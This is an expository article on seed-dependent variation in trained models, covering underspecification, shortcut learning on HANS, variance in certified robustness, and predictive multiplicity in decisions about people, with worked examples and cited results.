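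On the standard test, every model had an accuracy between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. The researchers then used HANS, a test designed to expose shortcuts. In MNLI, a sentence that reuses the words of another usually follows from it, so a model can do well by looking for shared words. HANS includes pairs for which this rule fails: "the judge thanked the nurse" doesn't imply "the nurse thanked the judge".

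The table shows the accuracy of the 100 models on five kinds of pair in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it. Random guessing would score 50%.

| First sentence | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the subject and object the other way round | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Contains an extra phrase, such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Contains a relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
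| Joins two nouns with "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Is in the passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A model that always missed the reversed sentences and one that got two thirds of them right could have almost the same score on MNLI, the standard test. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data about equally well, so small random differences decide which one a run reaches. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the models that did relatively well on the reversed sentences were in a different basin in weight space from those that relied on shared words.

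### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training recipe underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They argue that underspecification is common. It becomes a problem when those models behave differently in use.

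They illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects others at a rate $\beta$ and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, so early case numbers determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if $\beta$ is 0.3 and $D$ is 10, but also if $\beta$ is 0.7 and $D$ is 2. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and under 5% with the second. The pair of values that gradient descent finds depends on where it starts.

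D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in real systems. They retrained each system several times, confirmed that the ordinary scores were nearly equal, and then tested the retrained versions on data that differed from the training data in a relevant way. For ImageNet, they trained 50 ResNets from scratch. They also fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times from one checkpoint pretrained on 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

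| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet: familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The pixelated test has 50,000 images. If errors on different images were independent, then by Jordan's formula the standard deviation could be at most 0.22 points, because $e_i(1-e_i)$ is never more than ¼. The ResNets' standard deviation was more than ten times that, so some of them really were better than others at recognizing pixelated images, and ordinary accuracy gave no useful indication of which.

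D'Amour and colleagues also report that the ResNets disagreed on 50.9% of ObjectNet images, compared with 16.0% of ordinary ones. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the networks also made about three times as many errors on ObjectNet, and the disagreement rate was about two thirds of the test error in both cases. The variation in accuracy between networks is more informative, because on ObjectNet, but not on ordinary images, it was larger than randomly scattering the errors among the networks would produce.

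They found similar patterns in language models. They pretrained BERT-Large with five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was always between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then measured how strongly each model associated professions with women or men, and compared this with the share of women in those professions in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to accuracy. A model can therefore do the task well without relying heavily on gender, but the training procedure doesn't guarantee such a model.

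The medical evidence is more mixed. Ten versions of a model that detects eye disease varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the ordinary test, and the smaller number of new-camera images doesn't fully explain the difference. Ten versions of a skin-disease model also seemed to vary in how well they worked on different skin types. But only one of the four skin types tested showed more variation than sampling noise would readily explain (p = 0.03). With four tests, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

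Underspecification also occurs in linear models. The researchers built 1,000 of them to predict eye pressure from genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together in a population, so a model can use any one of them as a stand-in for the rest. The models used different stand-ins and did about equally well on British test subjects. Their accuracy on people from other backgrounds varied far more, and its correlation with their accuracy on the British subjects was only 0.135.

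### Certified robustness across ten seeds

A classifier is robust on an image if small changes to the pixels can't change the label it assigns. For small networks, a program can sometimes prove this, which testing many altered images can't do. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small ResNets on handwritten digits, changing only the seed. For each network, they gave a program five minutes per image on the same 100 test images to prove that changing each input value by up to $\varepsilon$ could not change the label.

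The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.057 points. At $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the program certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. If the results on different images were independent, the standard deviation could be at most five points, so the networks differed in overall robustness. When Le and Cao divided the images into two halves, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation above 0.96, whereas the seeds that did well in Jordan's study did not keep their advantage.

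The figure of 28.9 points makes the differences look larger than they are. Average certified robustness fell from 81.6% at $\varepsilon = 0.006$ to 22.3% at 0.008, so a network that tolerates slightly less change can lose most of its certificates. Around $\varepsilon = 0.007$, a gap of 29 points corresponds to a difference in tolerance of only about 0.001, or one seventh. An image without a certificate may also be safe, since the program may have run out of time.

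Le and Cao repeated the experiment with ten networks that look for frost in pictures of Mars. For five of the six values of $\varepsilon$, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, about what independent results could produce with 100 images. At the largest $\varepsilon$, it was 11.8 points. The correlation between the two halves was also much weaker, so the evidence for real differences between seeds is much less clear for this task.

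### How both findings can be true

Jordan's formula for independent errors is a special case of a more general one. Let $V$ be the average of $e_i(1-e_i)$ over all inputs of a given kind. Let $C$ be the average covariance between a network's errors on two different inputs, which measures how much those errors tend to occur together. Then, on average over test sets of size $n$,

$$\text{variance of test error} = \frac{V}{n} + \left(1-\frac1n\right)C.$$

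The first term comes from scattered mistakes and shrinks as the test set grows, but the second term does not shrink. $C$ is exactly the variance of the networks' true error. Runs differ in overall quality only if their errors come in groups.

On familiar images, $C$ is nearly zero. Each of two runs gets a few hundred images right that the other gets wrong, so their totals almost match. On HANS, a model that relies on shared words will miss most of the reversed sentences, while one that doesn't will get many of them right, so this one difference changes many answers at once.

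An ordinary test can easily hide a systematic error that only some runs make. Suppose half of all runs get every reversed sentence wrong and the other half get them all right. On a test made up of such sentences, accuracy has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points across runs. If they make up 0.1% of an ordinary test, the error contributes a standard deviation of only 0.05 points, much less than the noise from scattered mistakes on 10,000 examples.

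Jordan found the same contrast in 1,000 ResNets trained on ImageNet. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on images like the training images and 0.071 on a newly collected set meant to resemble them. On ObjectNet and a collection of artistic renderings it was about 0.18, and on sketches 0.26. Networks that did better on one of these collections usually weren't better on the others. The clearest exception was a weak correlation between accuracy on the sketches and accuracy on the artistic renderings, which also include many sketches.

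Some training recipes produce models of different quality even on data like the training data. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy across runs was 0.21 points for BERT-Base but 2.08 for BERT-Large. When runs vary as much as BERT-Large's did, it is worth training several models and keeping the best one.

### Predictive multiplicity

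Equal average accuracy doesn't help someone whose own prediction changes with the seed. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, study this problem for decisions about people. They start with a baseline model $h_0$, the one an organization would normally use, and consider the set $S_\varepsilon$ of all models of the same type whose error is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. They define two measures:

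$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{h\in S_\varepsilon} \mathbf 1[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{h\in S_\varepsilon}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)].$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different label under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share of labels that could change if the organization switched to one of those models.

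Suppose 100 people answer two yes-or-no questions, with 25 people giving each combination of answers. The correct label is "yes" if exactly one answer is yes. Four linear classifiers might label them as follows:

| Answers | Correct label | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, no | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| No, yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes, no | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
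| Yes, yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Each classifier labels 75 people correctly, which is the best a linear classifier can do here. Switching from A to any of the others changes 50 labels, so the discrepancy is 50%. But at least one of the other classifiers disagrees with A about each person, so the ambiguity is 100%.

Marx and colleagues computed both measures for linear classifiers on eight datasets about criminal defendants and released prisoners. For each person, they searched for the most accurate classifier that reversed the baseline's label. On COMPAS, a dataset about rearrest, the baseline had an error rate of about 33%. Among classifiers with an error rate at most one percentage point higher, the discrepancy was 17% and the ambiguity was 44%. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

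Ambiguity can differ widely between groups. For predictions of rearrest for a violent crime, it was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which adapts the measures to predicted probabilities, reports a different ranking for rearrest in general, with 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for African Americans.

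The disagreement rate between two runs can be much lower than the ambiguity among many runs. Two of McCoy and colleagues' models disagreed on 6.9% of the standard MNLI examples. All 100 models were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all were wrong on 526. Some models were right and others wrong on the remaining 28%, so at least that share of the predicted labels depended on the run. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports ambiguity of up to about 50% among similarly accurate networks on one dataset, and typically below 20% on pictures of clothing.

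### When the seed decides about a person

Suppose a lender could train 100 equally accurate networks, and 80 of them would approve an applicant. If the lender trains just one, the applicant has a one in five chance of being refused because of the random seed. The lender could explain how its network arrived at the refusal, but an equally accurate network would have approved the same application. A majority vote among many networks would make the decision more repeatable. But if only 51 of the 100 would approve, the vote gives almost no reason to prefer approval to refusal.

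Marx and colleagues recommend that organizations report ambiguity and discrepancy alongside test error. An organization could then give people with conflicting predictions the more favorable outcome, or decide not to use the model. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites work by Ganesh and colleagues, who found that randomness in training, which the seed controls, causes substantial variation in measures of how fairly a model treats different groups.

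A decision can stay the same even when the prediction given to the decision-maker changes. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different historical data to predict an applicant's chance of admission. The models put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the admissions officers. Seeing the more favorable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores were far apart.

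The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university never used the score as a cutoff. Where a score alone determines the outcome, no other information would offset a difference between models.

### Other causes of disagreement

If equally good training runs on the same data label an input differently, more than one label is compatible with the data, the recipe and the test score. The runs haven't necessarily learned different things about the world, because disagreement can have other causes.

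Ambiguous labels are one source of disagreement. Suppose 70% of people would call a blurred image a cat and 30% would call it a dog. If two networks learn these probabilities perfectly and each independently picks a label at random according to them, they will disagree 42% of the time, even though they have learned the same thing about the image. If each always chose the more likely label, they would never disagree. Networks that fit every training label can behave much like networks that pick at random in this way, as in Nakkiran and Bansal's experiment with mislabeled cats.

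Small samples are another cause of disagreement. A linear classifier with a convex loss can have a single best solution for each training set, in which case the seed doesn't affect the result. Two such classifiers trained on different samples of 100 people may still disagree often, because each sample differs slightly from the population by chance. More data of the same kind would reduce their disagreement. It would help less with McCoy and colleagues' models, because ordinary MNLI examples rarely show that the shared-word rule is wrong. Their training data would need to include the missing kinds of sentence.

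The amount of disagreement also depends on the training procedure, so a disagreement rate alone can't be used to determine how much the data leave undetermined. Jordan trained networks on the same images for either four or 64 epochs, and the shorter runs varied about 16 times as much in true accuracy. In another experiment, removing data augmentation and removing 80% of the training images each reduced average accuracy to 87.5%, but scores varied 3.5 times as much between runs without augmentation as between runs with fewer images.

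A researcher can separate some causes of disagreement by asking several people to label each input, collecting more data of the same kind, and training for longer. Disagreement that remains after all three is better evidence that several rules fit the data.

### Why agreement doesn't show that the data forced an answer

Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has one training example, with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and a target of 1. Any weights that add up to 1 fit it exactly. For a new input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, the weights (1, 0) predict 1 and the weights (3, −2) predict 5, so the data don't restrict this prediction at all.

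Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, because the two inputs in the training example are equal. The difference between the weights therefore never changes, and this difference is the prediction for the new input. If every run starts with both weights at zero, every run ends at (½, ½) and predicts 0, even though the data allow any prediction. If the starting weights are random, the runs disagree, and larger random starting weights produce more disagreement, although the same solutions fit the data.

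Real training recipes are also biased toward certain solutions in this way, so repeated runs sample only some of the solutions that fit the data. For this reason, D'Amour and colleagues describe their retraining experiments as a conservative test. To measure how much sampling can miss, Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 linear classifiers on the COMPAS data with a standard method and various settings. Among these classifiers, the ambiguity was 10% and the discrepancy 7%, compared with 44% and 17% in the full search.

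The runs nearly all agree on the passive sentences in HANS. All 100 models got at least 96% of them wrong, usually by treating "the nurse was thanked by the judge" as if it implied "the nurse thanked the judge". Training on MNLI may lead any model to make this mistake. But the models also shared their architecture, their pretrained weights and the rest of the recipe, any of which could be responsible. When D'Amour and colleagues varied the pretraining seed as well, models from different pretraining runs showed systematic differences on HANS and many similar tests. The growing similarity of larger language models during pretraining is ambiguous in the same way, because those runs share both their data and their recipe.

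Searching for models that disagree is a better way to find out what the data allow. Marx and colleagues did an exact search for linear classifiers. An exact search isn't practical for neural networks, but Rosenfeld and Garg's critics work on a similar principle. They are trained to agree with a network on familiar data and disagree with it on new data.

A search of this kind can overstate the problem because it counts models that nobody is likely to train. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that conflicting predictions may be far less common than worst-case analysis suggests, even when many different models are equally accurate. A developer can retrain a model to see how much the results of their own recipe vary in practice, and use a search to see how much other acceptable models could differ.

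### Traits that no test measures

If a trait hardly affects the test score, choosing the run with the best score does almost nothing to select for it. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments with BERT-Large, the correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was only 0.07. Picking the best of 100 models by MNLI accuracy alone would have given a developer little control over how the model handled reversed sentences.

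Retraining can reveal such a trait only if someone tests for it, and even then a few runs may miss it. A trait that appears in about a quarter of all runs would be absent from a set of ten about 5% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues therefore advise treating the result of a test like HANS as a fact about one trained model, not about its architecture or training method, so a developer who retrains a model has to test the new copy.
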